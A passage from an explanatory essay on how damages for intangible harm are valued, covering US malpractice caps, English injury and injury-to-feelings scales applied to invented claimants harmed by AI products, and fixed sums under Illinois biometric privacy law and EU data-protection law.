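| Patient died | $500,000 | $1,000,000 |

Even the 2033 figures are below what the original cap would have been worth in 2021.

A flat cap has no direct effect on awards below it and reduces awards most for people with the worst injuries. The economist Kip Viscusi found that victims of brain damage, paralysis and cancer stood to lose most. Avraham also worries about people with little or no income, who are mostly women, children and minorities. Their awards include little or nothing for lost wages, so the cap applies to a larger share of the total. Some may not find a lawyer to take the case.

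A cap also gives defendants little extra reason to guard against the worse of two injuries when the suffering from each is worth more than the cap. Under a $250,000 cap, an injury that causes $3 million of suffering costs the defendant no more than one that causes $300,000, apart from medical bills and lost wages.

### What caps do to payouts and premiums

Caps seem to reduce payments. Seth Seabury and colleagues studied a national sample of malpractice claims from 1985 to 2010 and estimated that caps lowered the average payment by 15 percent, or $42,980 (HealthDay, *Noneconomic damages caps cut malpractice payments by 15 percent*, 2014). *An Empirical Study of the Impact of Tort Reforms on Medical Malpractice* (Avraham, 2007) used a database of more than 100,000 settlement payments from 1991 to 1998 and found that caps reduced the number of payments and their average size.

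Sharkey (2005) found that caps on damages for pain and suffering had no statistically significant effect on total compensatory damages in malpractice verdicts from 1992, 1996 and 2001, in counties across 22 states. Sharkey thinks this may reflect a crossover effect, in which juries make up for a cap by awarding more for economic losses. The result is consistent with that explanation but does not prove it, because awards vary so much that a study could easily miss a moderate effect of caps.

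It is less clear that doctors pay lower premiums as a result. *The net effects of medical malpractice tort reform on health insurance losses* describes earlier research suggesting that, of all the malpractice reforms, caps do most to reduce insurers' losses. But *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026), a review of more than 100 pieces of evidence, finds mixed results on premiums. Earlier studies generally found that premiums fell after a cap. Of three later studies, two found no effect and the third found an effect in North Carolina.

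### Whether caps make hospitals less safe

If the prospect of large awards makes people more careful, a cap should make them less careful. Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The deterrent effect of tort law*, tested this with hospital records. They compared five states that adopted caps between 2003 and 2005 (Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas) with 26 states that did not. Their method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the second group from the change in the first over the same years. If injuries to patients rose by 20 percent in the states with new caps and by 5 percent elsewhere, they would attribute the 15-percentage-point difference to the caps.

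Zabinski and Black used records from 1999 to 2010 and pooled 22 measures of patient safety because each type of event was rare. Needleman reports that preventable injuries and other adverse events rose by an estimated 16 percent after the caps, while malpractice payouts per physician fell by 31 percent.

Nora Freeman Engstrom, who reviewed an earlier draft for Jotwell, found the result somewhat surprising. Only about 2 percent of negligently injured patients sue. Most doctors are insured, and their premiums typically do not depend on their claims records, so a careless doctor rarely pays more than a careful one. Engstrom also notes that the safety measures came from billing records, which miss some injuries, and that Zabinski and Black concede that some other change in the five states could have caused the decline in safety. The decline was gradual, and they found no visible rise in deaths.

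In *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, Frakes and Jena (2014) used the same general method on hospital records from 1979 to 2005 and found almost no effect of caps on the quality of care. A positive number in this table means care got worse after a cap. The last column gives the largest deterioration within the 95 percent confidence interval.

| Measure | Estimated change | Upper limit |
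| --- | --- | --- |
| Hospital deaths from selected conditions | +0.8% | +6.6% |
| Avoidable hospital admissions | +0.3% | +4.9% |
| Avoidable admissions where doctors had little discretion | −0.5% | +4.3% |
| Injuries to mothers in childbirth | −2.2% | +5.7% |
| Preventable complications of delivery | −1.2% | +6.9% |

All the upper limits are well below 16 percent, so imprecise estimates alone do not explain the disagreement. But the two studies measured largely different things. Zabinski and Black looked at a broad set of hospital mistakes, while Frakes and Jena focused on deaths, childbirth and the quality of care outside hospital. Most of Frakes and Jena's data also predate the five states' caps.

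The wider literature mostly suggests that liability risk has little or no effect on the quality of care. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies of whether greater liability risk is associated with better care. Of 20 studies of deaths outside obstetrics, 15 found no evidence of an association and 5 found limited evidence. Of 12 studies of other measures, such as safety incidents and patient satisfaction, 7 found no evidence and 5 found limited evidence.

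In their editorial on this review, *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care*, Sage and Underhill (2020) warn that it combined changes in the law with quite different measures of risk, such as premiums, and that this may have biased it towards finding no effect. Needleman adds that small studies of rare events often miss real effects, and says that the estimates in all but one of the studies were consistent with care being worse where liability is weaker. Frakes and Jena's estimates give that claim little support, since they fall on both sides of zero.

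Courtemanche and Garuccio, whose research received funding from the Kentucky Hospital Association, conclude that caps do not generally harm patients, though they count two findings of worse care outside obstetrics, including Zabinski and Black's. Caps seem to have little effect on most deaths in hospital but may well lead to more nonfatal mistakes.

Frakes and Jena suggest that the effect is weak because malpractice law mostly judges doctors by what other doctors do, so a doctor who follows custom has little reason to do better, however large the awards are. They found that care changed much more when states stopped judging doctors by local custom and adopted a national standard. Care improved substantially where the new standard was higher than local practice, and it did not get worse where the standard was lower. Courts could likewise judge chatbot developers by what other developers do,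 in which case a company that matched its competitors' weak safeguards would have little to fear from a large award.

### Mental harm without a visible injury

A severity scale designed for physical injuries is of little use to Daniel. The nine-grade scale that Bovbjerg, Sloan and Blumstein used puts "emotional only" injuries, such as fright, in the lowest grade, one below cuts and bruises that heal without delay. Daniel lost his job and spent three weeks in a psychiatric ward, but the scale has no higher grade for a purely mental injury.

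Roselle Wissler and colleagues, whom Avraham cites, found that people's overall impressions of an injury's severity predicted awards better than the scale's nine grades did. This is reassuring about jurors, who may judge severity better than the scale does, but it is little help to an insurer setting a premium in advance.

Proof is also less straightforward. Under the cases that the Judicial Council of California collects alongside its instruction, a claimant can describe ordinary anxiety or shock without an expert but needs one for a psychiatric disorder beyond common experience. Anna could tell the jury herself how it felt to walk into work after her colleagues had seen the picture. Daniel would need a psychiatrist to testify, and the company would probably hire another to dispute that testimony.

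An appeal court can also check an award against a visible injury. In one of these cases, a jury found that negligence had caused an injury that required spinal surgery and a metal plate, but awarded nothing for pain. The appeal court held that this was inadequate as a matter of law. An appeal court would find it harder to overrule a jury that awarded Daniel nothing for his fear, because the jury might have believed the company's psychiatrist.

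Caps take a larger share of awards like Daniel's, which are mostly for suffering. Suppose a jury values the suffering of two people at $1 million each. One is paralysed and has $3 million in medical costs and lost earnings, while Daniel has $60,000. A $250,000 cap reduces the first award from $4 million to $3.25 million, a loss of 19 percent. It reduces Daniel's from $1.06 million to $310,000, a loss of 71 percent. A lawyer who takes a third of the award would earn about $103,000 from Daniel's case instead of $353,000, though the case would need just as many expert witnesses.

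The crossover that Sharkey describes would not help him much either. A jury can award a generous sum for decades of nursing care for someone who is paralysed, but has much less room to do so for a three-week hospital stay. Maria's only economic loss may be the fee from one client.

California's cap applies only to malpractice, so it would not limit an ordinary claim against a chatbot company or a verdict like the one in 2026 against Meta and YouTube. Some other states' caps cover injury claims more broadly, which an insurer would welcome. With a $250,000 limit, a thousand claims like Daniel's could cost it at most $250 million for suffering, and part of what it saved would be money the jury thought Daniel should have.

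## Published scales for injury and hurt feelings in England

In England, judges rather than juries set the damages in almost all injury cases. They start from published ranges for different types and severities of injury, and can look up earlier awards. Lawyers call such a published scale a tariff. The ranges for psychiatric illness and hurt feelings only guide the judge, but ministers fix exact sums for whiplash after a road accident.

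### The Judicial College Guidelines

Judges take most of their ranges from the Judicial College Guidelines, a book whose 18th edition came out on 9 April 2026. Temple Garden Chambers' *Publication of the 18th edition of the Judicial College Guidelines* (2026) lists two judges and three barristers in the working party that produced it. Scott (2026), in *Judicial College Guidelines (18th Edition)*, calls the book "a distillation of decided cases", so its ranges come from past awards rather than the working party's own view of what an injury is worth. Courts do not have to follow the book, as Folan, Allchorne and Fuller (2026) point out in *18th edition of Judicial College Guidelines published*, but most negotiations and trials start from it.

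The chapter on psychiatric damage has separate scales for general psychiatric injury, post-traumatic stress disorder and the effects of sexual or physical abuse. Doughty Street Chambers' *Stress at Work Seminar* (2024) lists the factors that decide where a claimant falls on a scale. The judge considers how well the person copes with life, education and work, how their relationships have been affected, and whether they have sought medical help. The judge also considers how far treatment would succeed, the prognosis and the person's future vulnerability.

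The general scale has four grades. The descriptions below follow the Employment Tribunals' judgment in *Roberta Ghiotto v Hawkwell House Hotel Limited* (2026), and the ranges are estimates for the 18th edition.

| Grade | Typical claimant | Approximate range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Severe | Marked problems with work and relationships, very poor prognosis | £71,000 to £154,000 |
| Moderately severe | Significant problems, but a better prognosis | £25,000 to £71,000 |
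| Moderate | Substantial effect on daily life, but treatable | £8,000 to £25,000 |
| Less severe | Disabling illness or anxiety, with recovery within a few months | £2,000 to £8,000 |

Most ranges in the new edition are the old ones raised by about 8.26 percent, the rise in the Retail Prices Index (RPI) between August 2023 and August 2025. The estimates are based on the rounded ranges in Wright Hassall's *Psychiatric and psychological injury*, a law firm's guide that predates the new edition, raised by the same percentage. The estimates for the lowest grade start from older figures in the Ghiotto judgment, so they include both the previous edition's 22 percent rise and the new one.

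Moore Barlow's *The Judicial College Guidelines and its role in personal injury claims* gives a range for post-traumatic stress disorder of £4,820 to £122,850 in the previous edition of the Guidelines, or roughly £5,200 to £133,000 now. The lowest sums are for people who recover almost completely within a year or two, and the highest are for people with permanent effects on every part of life.

Daniel would do better under these grades than under the American severity scale that ranked every purely emotional injury below cuts and bruises. If he recovered within a few months, he might get less than £8,000. If he never worked again, he could get more than £100,000 for his suffering, plus lost earnings.

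Ritchie, a High Court judge, applied this method in *ABC & Anor v XYZ* (2026), where the claimant's former partner had abused and threatened her for more than a decade. He thought her injuries could fall under any of the three scales, because the scales overlap, and chose the one for abuse as the closest match. He then chose the severe grade, which ranged from £116,000 to £194,000 after he adjusted it for inflation.

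Ritchie looked at past awards to place her within that range. One, worth about £124,700 in today's money, went to a woman with severe and lasting post-traumatic stress after a rape. Another, worth about £138,800, went to a woman who had been admitted to psychiatric hospitals 47 times, and he thought she had suffered more than this claimant. The claimant's lawyer asked for £130,000, and nobody argued for less because the defendant did not take part. Ritchie awarded £125,000.

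### The Vento bands

The psychiatric scale has no grade for a person who is humiliated but not ill. If the humiliation came from unlawful discrimination, an employment tribunal can award damages for injury to feelings. The claimant doesn't need a diagnosis, but she has to prove that the discrimination hurt her feelings and how badly.

The Court of Appeal divided awards for hurt feelings into three bands in *Vento v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire Police*. The presidents of the employment tribunals now raise the bands every April in line with the RPI. The *Eighth Addendum to Presidential Guidance* (Walker and Clarke, 2026) sets the current figures, and Clarkslegal lists the 2017 figures.

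| Band | Claims from September 2017 | Claims from 6 April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lower: less serious cases, such as a one-off incident | £800 to £8,400 | £1,300 to £12,600 |
| Middle | £8,400 to £25,200 | £12,600 to £37,700 |
| Upper: the most serious cases, such as a long campaign of harassment | £25,200 to £42,000 | £37,700 to £62,900 |

Awards in exceptional cases can exceed the upper band. The tribunal applies the bands in force on the date the claimant presented the claim, even if it decides the case much later.

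Under the Ghiotto judgment, the award depends mainly on how the discrimination affected the claimant, and only indirectly on how bad the discrimination was. The tribunal considers her own description of the injury, how long the effects lasted, and their impact on her work and private life. Malicious or high-handed conduct can increase the award if it made the hurt worse, but the extra money is still meant as compensation. Two people rejected by the same biased software can therefore receive very different sums, so an employer cannot predict the cost of a claim from the software's faults alone.

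### One claimant under both scales

Grace, another invented claimant, has a stammer and works in a bank's call centre. When she applies for a promotion, an AI tool that scores recorded interviews rates her speech unsuitable for dealing with clients. Her manager reads the rating out at a team meeting. For four months she dreads going to work and stops speaking in front of colleagues. Then her father dies, and soon afterwards she develops moderate depression. She takes five months off work and responds well to treatment. The tribunal finds that the bank discriminated against her because of her disability.

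The tribunal would value her hurt feelings and her illness separately. The rating was a single incident, which suggests the lower Vento band, but it affected her working life for months. Suppose the tribunal starts with £18,000 for hurt feelings, in the middle band. It might start with £15,000, in the moderate grade, for the depression that a psychiatrist has diagnosed.

The bank should pay only for harm it caused. If the psychiatrist attributes a third of the depression to her father's death, the tribunal can take £5,000 off. The tribunal could not deduct anything just because Grace was unusually prone to depression, since a wrongdoer has to take the victim as it finds her (the eggshell skull principle). If she had already been ill, the bank would pay only for making the illness worse, and it could also ask for a discount for the chance that she would have fallen ill anyway.

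The tribunal also has to avoid compensating Grace twice for the same suffering. Irwin Mitchell's *Discrimination* lists depression among the factors tribunals consider when valuing injury to feelings, so her misery during those five months could easily count under both headings. If £4,000 of the first £18,000 was for that misery, the tribunal should deduct it.

| | Injury to feelings | Psychiatric injury |
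| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting figure | £18,000 | £15,000 |
| Share caused by her father's death | none | −£5,000 |
| Suffering counted twice | −£4,000 | none |
| Award | £14,000 | £10,000 |

Finally, the tribunal checks that the total, here £24,000 before lost pay and interest, is sensible. The £4,000 is the least certain figure in the table, because the tribunal has no scale for deciding how much of someone's unhappiness is hurt feelings and how much is illness.

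Real awards follow much the same pattern. In the Employment Tribunals' *CX v Secretary of State for Justice* (2026), a former prison officer with a long history of depression won £17,500 for injury to feelings and £14,500 for personal injury after sex discrimination and harassment. The award came more than four years after she left the job, and interest on the first sum added £6,555. A tribunal can also make a single award for both kinds of harm, as in the Employment Tribunals' *Ms J Nnaji v Spar UK Ltd* (2026), where the judge awarded £30,000.

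### The whiplash tariff

Whiplash is a neck or back injury common in car accidents. The British government thought that too many minor or exaggerated claims for it were raising motor insurance premiums, so in 2021 it introduced a fixed tariff in England and Wales for whiplash lasting up to two years. The Ministry of Justice's *The whiplash tariff and guidance on minor psychological injuries* (2025) gives the current sums, three of which are below.

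| How long the whiplash lasts | Whiplash only | With minor psychological injury |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 3 months | £275 | £300 |
| More than 9 and up to 12 months | £1,510 | £1,595 |
| More than 18 and up to 24 months | £4,830 | £4,975 |

The extra payment for psychological injury is between £25 and £145. It covers problems such as anxiety about travelling or occasional loss of sleep, if they are secondary to the whiplash and are not a diagnosable disorder. The payment depends only on how long the whiplash lasts, so someone whose neck recovers in two months but who is nervous in cars for a year gets £300. Someone who is nervous but has no whiplash gets nothing.

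These sums are low compared with those in the Guidelines. Scott notes that a back injury lasting 17 months is worth £5,750 to £10,420 on the ordinary scale. The tariff for whiplash of the same length is £3,445. A judge can add up to 20 percent, but only in exceptional circumstances.

It's unclear how well the reform has worked. The government reviewed the tariff before raising it by about 15 percent in May 2025, but Legal Futures' *Whiplash tariff set to rise 15% as Mahmood finally publishes review* reports that the review did not test whether the reforms had met their aims. The government found no sign that claimants were exaggerating their injuries to reach a higher band, but it heard that disagreement over what counts as a minor psychological injury had led to more second medical reports. Such disagreement can make even a payment of £25 to £145 expensive to administer.

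### Whether scales are a good idea

Published ranges should make awards more consistent, because they give English claimants with similar illnesses the same starting point. The top of the severe psychiatric grade in England is only about twice the bottom, while American awards for the most serious permanent injuries varied more than a hundredfold in the Florida and Kansas City study. The comparison is a little unfair, since the American figures also included medical bills and lost income, and English judges can go outside a range.

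Scales also make claims easier to settle. If Daniel's lawyer and the company's lawyer agree that his illness is moderate, their dispute narrows to a figure between £8,000 and £25,000. An insurer that expects 1,000 such claims can estimate that compensation for the suffering will total between £8 million and £25 million. Weightmans' *The 18th edition of the Judicial College Guidelines*, written by lawyers who advise insurers, warns that the ranges are only a starting point for reserves, the money an insurer sets aside for claims.

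The ranges rose by 22 percent in 2024 and 8.26 percent in 2026, or about 32 percent in total. According to Marsh's *The 18th edition of the Judicial College Guidelines* (2026), the new figures took effect on publication, and insurers should review their reserves for open claims. An insurer that set its premium in 2023 may therefore have to settle claims at 2026 levels.

A scale also leaves the rest of a claim as uncertain as before. The former prison officer in the CX case asked for between £1.2 million and £1.6 million, mainly because she thought she might be unable to work for up to ten years. The tribunal awarded her about £11,400 for financial losses, before interest. For an insurer, that disagreement mattered far more than where her hurt feelings fell in the Vento bands. Insurers also can't use a scale to predict how many people will claim, or how many of them will prove that a chatbot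 made them ill.

A more basic objection is that nobody has measured whether the figures are right. Judges start from the Guidelines, and the working party bases the next edition on what judges award. If the early awards were too low, later ones will tend to be too low as well, even after adjustment for inflation. If people's willingness to pay implied that preventing a moderate depression was worth £60,000, an award of £15,000 would give a company only a quarter of the incentive it should have to prevent one. This objection applies more to the English figures than to scales in general, since a government could publish a scale based on willingness to pay if it trusted the estimates.

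Which index to use when adjusting awards for inflation is open to dispute. According to Scott, the Retail Prices Index (RPI) rises around 1 percentage point a year faster than the main alternative, the Consumer Prices Index. Over twenty years, using the RPI would make awards about 22 percent higher. The working party has left the choice of index to the courts, and Walker and Clarke acknowledge the RPI's shortcomings but still use it.

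New kinds of harm can go a long time without a suitable range. Miscarriage had no section of its own until the 18th edition, when there were enough decided cases to support one. Sexual abuse had no specific text before the 6th edition, according to 12KBW's *Part 2*, and did not get its own category until the 16th. AI companies could lengthen the delay by settling privately, because the working party would then have no judgment to draw on.

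The delay matters little to Daniel, because the psychiatric scale grades an illness by its effects, whatever caused it. It matters more to Anna. Keoghs' *Damages in abuse claims* reports that judges using the abuse scale should now consider "whether any images have been published". But that scale is for victims of sexual or physical abuse, and a court might not treat a fake picture as either kind of abuse. Maria has neither an illness nor a discrimination claim, so her award would depend on the separate practice of libel judges.

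Scales also give insurers an obvious target, because a minister can change every whiplash payment with one set of regulations, while lowering American jury awards requires persuading many juries or passing a cap. The Law Society, which represents solicitors, argued in *Personal injury* that the whiplash reforms would deny victims fair compensation and access to legal support. Its members earn fees from such claims, but the gap between £3,445 and at least £5,750 for injuries of the same duration is hard to explain except by cost.

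There is still a reasonable case for low whiplash payments. Drivers pay the premiums and might themselves be injured, so many may prefer cheaper insurance to a larger payment for a sore neck. That argument does not apply to Anna, because she never used the app.

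## Small sums for many people in privacy law

English damages scales help only people who bring a claim. They do little about harm spread thinly across many people, which is common in privacy cases, because most victims have too little at stake to sue.

The US state of Illinois has tried to solve this problem with statutory damages, which are sums set by law for each violation that victims can collect without proving a loss. American legislatures have since written fixed sums into some laws on sexual deepfakes and chatbots. The European Union lets people claim for even very slight harm, but each claimant has to prove the harm.

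### The Illinois biometric law

In the early 2000s, a company called Pay By Touch let shoppers in Illinois pay for groceries with a fingerprint. It filed for bankruptcy in 2007, and its parent company began offering the fingerprint database to creditors. The state legislature responded in 2008 by unanimously passing the Biometric Information Privacy Act, according to *Plaintiff's Unopposed Motion for and Memorandum in Support of Preliminary Approval* (2024), a court filing in a later case.

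The Act covers fingerprints, voiceprints, retina scans and scans of the hand or face. Before collecting them, a company must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get a signed release. It also generally needs consent to pass the data on. The damages section, the Illinois General Assembly's *740 ILCS 14/20*, sets damages of $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. Victims can claim their actual loss instead if it is larger, and they can recover legal fees.

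The Illinois Supreme Court confirmed in Rosenbach v. Six Flags (2019) that a claimant needs no injury beyond the violation itself. An amusement park had taken a 14-year-old boy's thumbprint for a season pass without the required consent. His mother could sue on his behalf without showing that anyone had misused the print or that he was upset.

Most of these cases are class actions, in which one or a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. The result binds everyone who does not opt out. Fixed sums make class actions much easier because the court doesn't have to assess how much a fingerprint scanner distressed each of thousands of workers. In October 2025, a court gave final approval to a $12.1 million settlement for about 7,700 current and former workers at Speedway, a chain of petrol stations, according to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* (2025). That is about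 $1,570 each before legal fees, for a harm that few of them would have sued over alone.

Other classes have received much less. The court filing mentions one settlement that provided only credit monitoring and another that paid $270 to each person who filed a claim and returned the unclaimed money to the company.

### Counting every scan

Latrina Cothron managed a restaurant for the fast-food chain White Castle, where she scanned her finger to see her pay stubs and use the computer. She said the company did not ask for her consent until 2018, ten years after the Act took effect. White Castle argued that she had sued too late because her claim arose with the first scan in 2008. Cothron replied that every scan gave her a new claim.

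The Illinois Supreme Court agreed with Cothron by four votes to three. Writing for the majority in *Cothron v. White Castle System, Inc*, Rochford (2023) reasoned that the system had to capture Cothron's fingerprint again each time to compare it with the stored copy, so each scan was a new collection without consent. By similar reasoning, each transmission of the data to an outside company was a new disclosure.

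The argument was about a deadline, but it greatly affected damages because the Act sets a sum "for each violation". Insurance Journal (2023) reported White Castle's estimate that claims by up to 9,500 workers could exceed $17 billion. That is about $1.79 million per worker or, at $1,000 per violation, about seven violations a week for five years. Three or four scans a week would produce that many if each scan and each transmission counted separately.

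| How the violations are counted | Per worker | Total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White Castle's estimate, counting every scan | about $1.79 million | $17 billion |
| One reckless or intentional violation each | $5,000 | $47.5 million |
| One negligent violation each | $1,000 | $9.5 million |
| What White Castle agreed to pay | $968 | $9.4 million |

White Castle wanted to alarm the court, so it had reason to choose a large number. But the sum is easy to reproduce by assuming ordinary working habits, and no one in the class had to show that a scan had harmed them.

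The company settled for $9,394,440, to be shared equally among an estimated 9,705 workers, who did not need to submit a claim form. A judge gave final approval in August 2024, according to Mealey's *$9.39M White Castle Finger Scan Class Settlement Granted Final Approval* (2024). The settlement was about 1/1,800 of the $17 billion, and very close to what one negligent violation per worker would have cost.

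The threat of $17 billion in damages may have given the workers some bargaining power, but the court had already signalled that they were unlikely to receive that much. The majority noted that a winning claimant "may" recover damages under the Act, which suggested that judges can award less than the full amount and need not destroy a business.

That remark soon affected another case. A jury had found that the railway company BNSF violated the Act 45,600 times, and at $5,000 per violation the award came to $228 million. The trial judge ruled that damages were discretionary, threw out the award and ordered a new trial on the amount, as Capitol Fax's *Federal judge rules that BIPA penalties are discretionary, vacates $228 million award* (2023) reported. BNSF then settled for $75 million.

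Discretion over damages protects companies from ruin, but it also makes a fixed sum much less useful to an insurer. An insurer that knows it will owe $5,000 for each of 45,600 violations can calculate the total of $228 million. If a jury may choose any total up to that amount, the insurer must guess what the jury will award.

### One recovery per person

The majority in Cothron's case also invited the legislature to clarify its intent. An amendment that took effect in August 2024 entitles someone who has had the same fingerprint taken repeatedly by the same method to "at most, one recovery". A similar limit applies to repeated disclosures to the same recipient, so an employer that sends a worker's print to two companies could still face more than one claim from that worker.

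The legislature did not specify in the amendment whether it applied to pending lawsuits. In April 2026 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, decided that it did. Brennan (2026), in *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company*, explained that under Illinois law changes to procedure apply to pending cases, but changes to people's rights and duties do not. Illinois courts treat changes to remedies as procedural. Brennan classed the amendment as a change to remedies because the legislature had altered only the section on damages, not the rules about consent.

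Reginald Clay, a truck driver, said that the Union Pacific railway had scanned his fingerprints about 1,500 times. The ruling cut the amount he could seek for intentional violations from $7.5 million to $5,000.

The workers had argued that turning a thousand violations into one must be a substantive change, and at least one trial judge had found this obvious. Their argument has some force, since losing $7.495 million seems more than procedural. But if judges never had to award the full amount, Clay had no right to it. *Major Biometric Win for Business in Illinois* (2026), by Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, also notes that there was no evidence that any of the workers had suffered actual harm or a data breach.

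The question of whether the amendment applies retroactively may come up again, because federal courts only predict how the Illinois Supreme Court would decide a question of Illinois law. Thompson Coburn's *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Damages Amendment Applies Retroactively* notes that the state's appeal courts had not yet ruled on it. It adds that claims may now fall below the minimum dollar amount for some federal cases. More claims could then go to state courts, where the answer is less certain.

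### A share of Clearview AI

Limiting each person to one recovery helps an employer with 9,500 workers much more than it helps a company with a database of millions of faces. Clearview AI copies photographs from public websites and uses AI to analyse the faces in them, so a customer with a picture of a stranger can find other pictures of that person. After The New York Times wrote about the company in January 2020, people sued it in Illinois and New York, and the courts combined the cases.

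The retired judge who mediated the settlement talks said that Clearview, a start-up, could not pay a judgment even in the tens of millions of dollars. The two sides instead agreed that the class would receive the value of a 23 percent stake in the company if it went public or was sold. A court-appointed official could also sell the stake or, until the end of September 2027, demand 17 percent of Clearview's revenue since the settlement's approval. Clearview was valued at $225 million in January 2024, which made the stake worth about $51.75 million. Facebook had settled claims under the same Act for $650 million, Google for $100 million and TikTok for $92 million.

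Under the Clearview settlement, people in Illinois would have received ten shares each, people in California, New York and Virginia five, and everyone else one. Biometric Update's *Clearview settles BIPA lawsuit, plaintiffs take 23% of company* reported that the lawyers could take up to 39.1 percent, which would leave about $31.5 million for the class. If 1 million people in Illinois and 20 million people in states with one share all collected, they would hold 30 million shares. Each share would be worth $1.05, so someone in Illinois would get $10.50.

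Under the Act, the same million people in Illinois could have sought at least $1 billion. That was more than four times what Clearview was worth, so the company could not have paid most of it, and a trial might have left the class with nothing.

In July 2026 the Seventh Circuit cancelled the approval of the settlement and sent the case back to the trial court. Hamilton (2026), in *In re Clearview AI*, accepted that a stake in a company can be a fair way to pay a class, but rejected this deal because nobody had negotiated for the people who were to get only one share. Every class representative who supported the deal came from one of the four favoured states. Hamilton wrote that the Illinois claims are probably worth more, but that a court cannot tell whether ten to one is the right ratio if the people getting one share had no representative.

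Two class members had also objected that the deal tied their compensation to the growth of the business they were suing. Hamilton gave this objection little weight here, partly because they had not identified any statute that Clearview's current practices clearly violated. But tying compensation to growth does weaken the settlement as a deterrent. A 23 percent stake works like a tax on profits. It makes the company less valuable to its founders, which might discourage others from starting a similar one, but it gives Clearview no reason to prefer a less intrusive product.

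### Who pays for the fingerprints

Businesses that were sued under the Act sought coverage from their insurers, many of which had sold them ordinary liability policies without considering biometric data. In the leading case, West Bend v. Krishna, a customer of a tanning salon near Chicago said the salon had scanned her fingerprint and shared it with an outside company without her consent. The salon's policies covered claims over the "publication" of material that violates a person's right to privacy.

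West Bend, the insurer, argued that giving data to a single company was not publication, because publication means telling the public. It also relied on an exclusion written for laws about unwanted faxes, emails and similar messages. In 2021 the Illinois Supreme Court rejected both arguments. It held that sharing something with one other party can be publication, and that the exclusion covered only laws about methods of communication. West Bend had to pay for the salon's defence, because an insurer generally owes a defence if the allegations might fall within the policy, even if the claim later fails.

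A salon that had scanned 2,000 customers would face at least $2 million in claims at $1,000 each. The insurer would have set the salon's premium based on risks such as burns and falls on wet floors.

Insurers responded by adding exclusions that name biometric data or the Act. These exclusions apply only to policies sold afterwards, so insurers still had to argue about the wording of older ones. Courts disagreed about a broad exclusion for laws that restrict the collection or distribution of information. In 2023 the Seventh Circuit found it too ambiguous to enforce in Citizens v. Wynndalco, which concerned a firm sued for helping to supply Clearview's software to the Chicago police. Later that year an Illinois appeal court disagreed with the Seventh Circuit's approach and enforced similar wording in National Fire v. Visual Pak.

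The new exclusions limit insurers' losses, but they leave a small business to pay any claim itself, so its workers may have little money to collect. They also remove a reason for insurers to check that businesses comply with the law. An insurer might have asked about consent forms, for example, before agreeing to cover a fingerprint scanner.

### Proving harm under European law

Article 82 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to compensation for harm caused by a violation of the regulation, including harm that costs them no money. It sets no amount, so national courts decide how much to award. The Court of Justice of the European Union interprets the article.

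The EU Court of Justice issued its first major ruling on compensation for non-material harm under the GDPR, UI v. Österreichische Post, in May 2023. The Austrian postal service had used an algorithm to predict people's political views from their addresses and other characteristics. The algorithm linked one man to a party he did not support. He said he was upset and felt exposed, and he claimed €1,000, although the service had not passed the prediction to anyone else.

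The court held that he had to prove a violation, actual harm, and a causal link between the two. Unlike in Illinois, the violation alone was not enough. But the harm did not have to reach any minimum level of seriousness, so an Austrian court could not reject his claim just because his distress was slight.

The court has since had to decide what counts as harm when no one is known to have misused the data. Hackers had stolen data on more than 6 million people from Bulgaria's tax agency, and one woman sued because she was afraid that someone would misuse hers. The court ruled in December 2023 that such fear can count as harm if it is well founded. A month later it ruled on the case of a customer whose paperwork an electronics shop had handed to another customer. Staff got it back within about half an hour, and there was no sign that the other customer had read it. The court held that a purely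 hypothetical risk of misuse does not justify compensation.

In September 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered the case of a job applicant whose salary negotiations a bank employee had disclosed to a third party. The applicant felt humiliated and worried that other employers would find out. heise online's *Job application data breach* reports that the judges allowed compensation for negative feelings such as worry and annoyance. The court went a little further in March 2026, when it ruled, according to a CJEU press release, that harm can include losing control of one's data or being unsure whether a company has processed it.

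The same case showed how people might exploit a rule like this. A man signed up for a German optician's newsletter and asked thirteen days later what data the company held on him. When it refused to answer, he claimed €1,000. CMS's *CJEU on the GDPR* calls people who repeatedly do this to collect compensation "GDPR hoppers". The court held that a company can refuse even a person's first request if it is abusive. Relevant factors include how soon the request came and whether the person had to provide the data. Reed Smith's *Access denied* nevertheless argues that the ruling significantly increases companies' exposure to claims.

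### Compensation without punishment

Awards under Article 82 may only compensate. According to the law firm DAC Beachcroft, courts may not raise the amount because the company behaved badly or lower it because the victim has also obtained an order to stop the violation. In a 2024 case about unwanted advertising, the court added that judges should not use the criteria for regulators' fines, and that several violations involving the same processing of a person's data do not by themselves justify a higher award. Under that approach, Clay's award for 1,500 scans would have been little higher than for one, unless the repetition made him feel worse.

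The EU leaves most of the deterrence to regulators, who can fine a company up to 4 percent of its worldwide annual turnover for the most serious violations. In principle this avoids the conflict between deterrence and insurance, because the state rather than the victim collects the extra money. It works only if regulators find the violations and set suitable fines.

Awards tend to be small. In Bindl v. Commission (2025), the EU's General Court awarded a German man €400 because he was left unsure what would happen to his data. He had used a "Sign in with Facebook" link on a European Commission website to register for an event, and the link sent his IP address to Facebook's owner, Meta, in the United States without the required safeguards. The court applied a separate regulation for the EU's own institutions, which gives a similar right to compensation.

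In November 2024, Germany's Federal Court of Justice saw no objection to setting an even smaller sum, around €100, as compensation for the loss of control over personal data alone. Strangers had used a Facebook search feature to collect the details of about 533 million users, including about 6 million in Germany, and the data appeared online in 2021. The court ruled that losing control of the data was harm in itself, even if nobody had misused it and the person was not afraid. DAC Beachcroft reports that the court confirmed in November 2025 that loss of control can be enough.

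If all 6 million German users received €100, Meta would owe €600 million, more than twice the €265 million that the Irish regulator fined it over the same leak. At €100 for each of the 533 million users worldwide, the total would be €53.3 billion, although most of them live outside the EU and could not rely on this ruling. If only 1 percent of the German users claimed successfully, Meta would pay €6 million.

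As with the English scales, an insurer could predict the size of these claims better than their number. The German ruling has also moved the law some way towards a fixed sum, since a user only has to show that the data leaked to receive about €100. A worker in Illinois is in much the same position, except that the payment there is ten times as large and can be collected automatically for the whole group.

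### England without a class action

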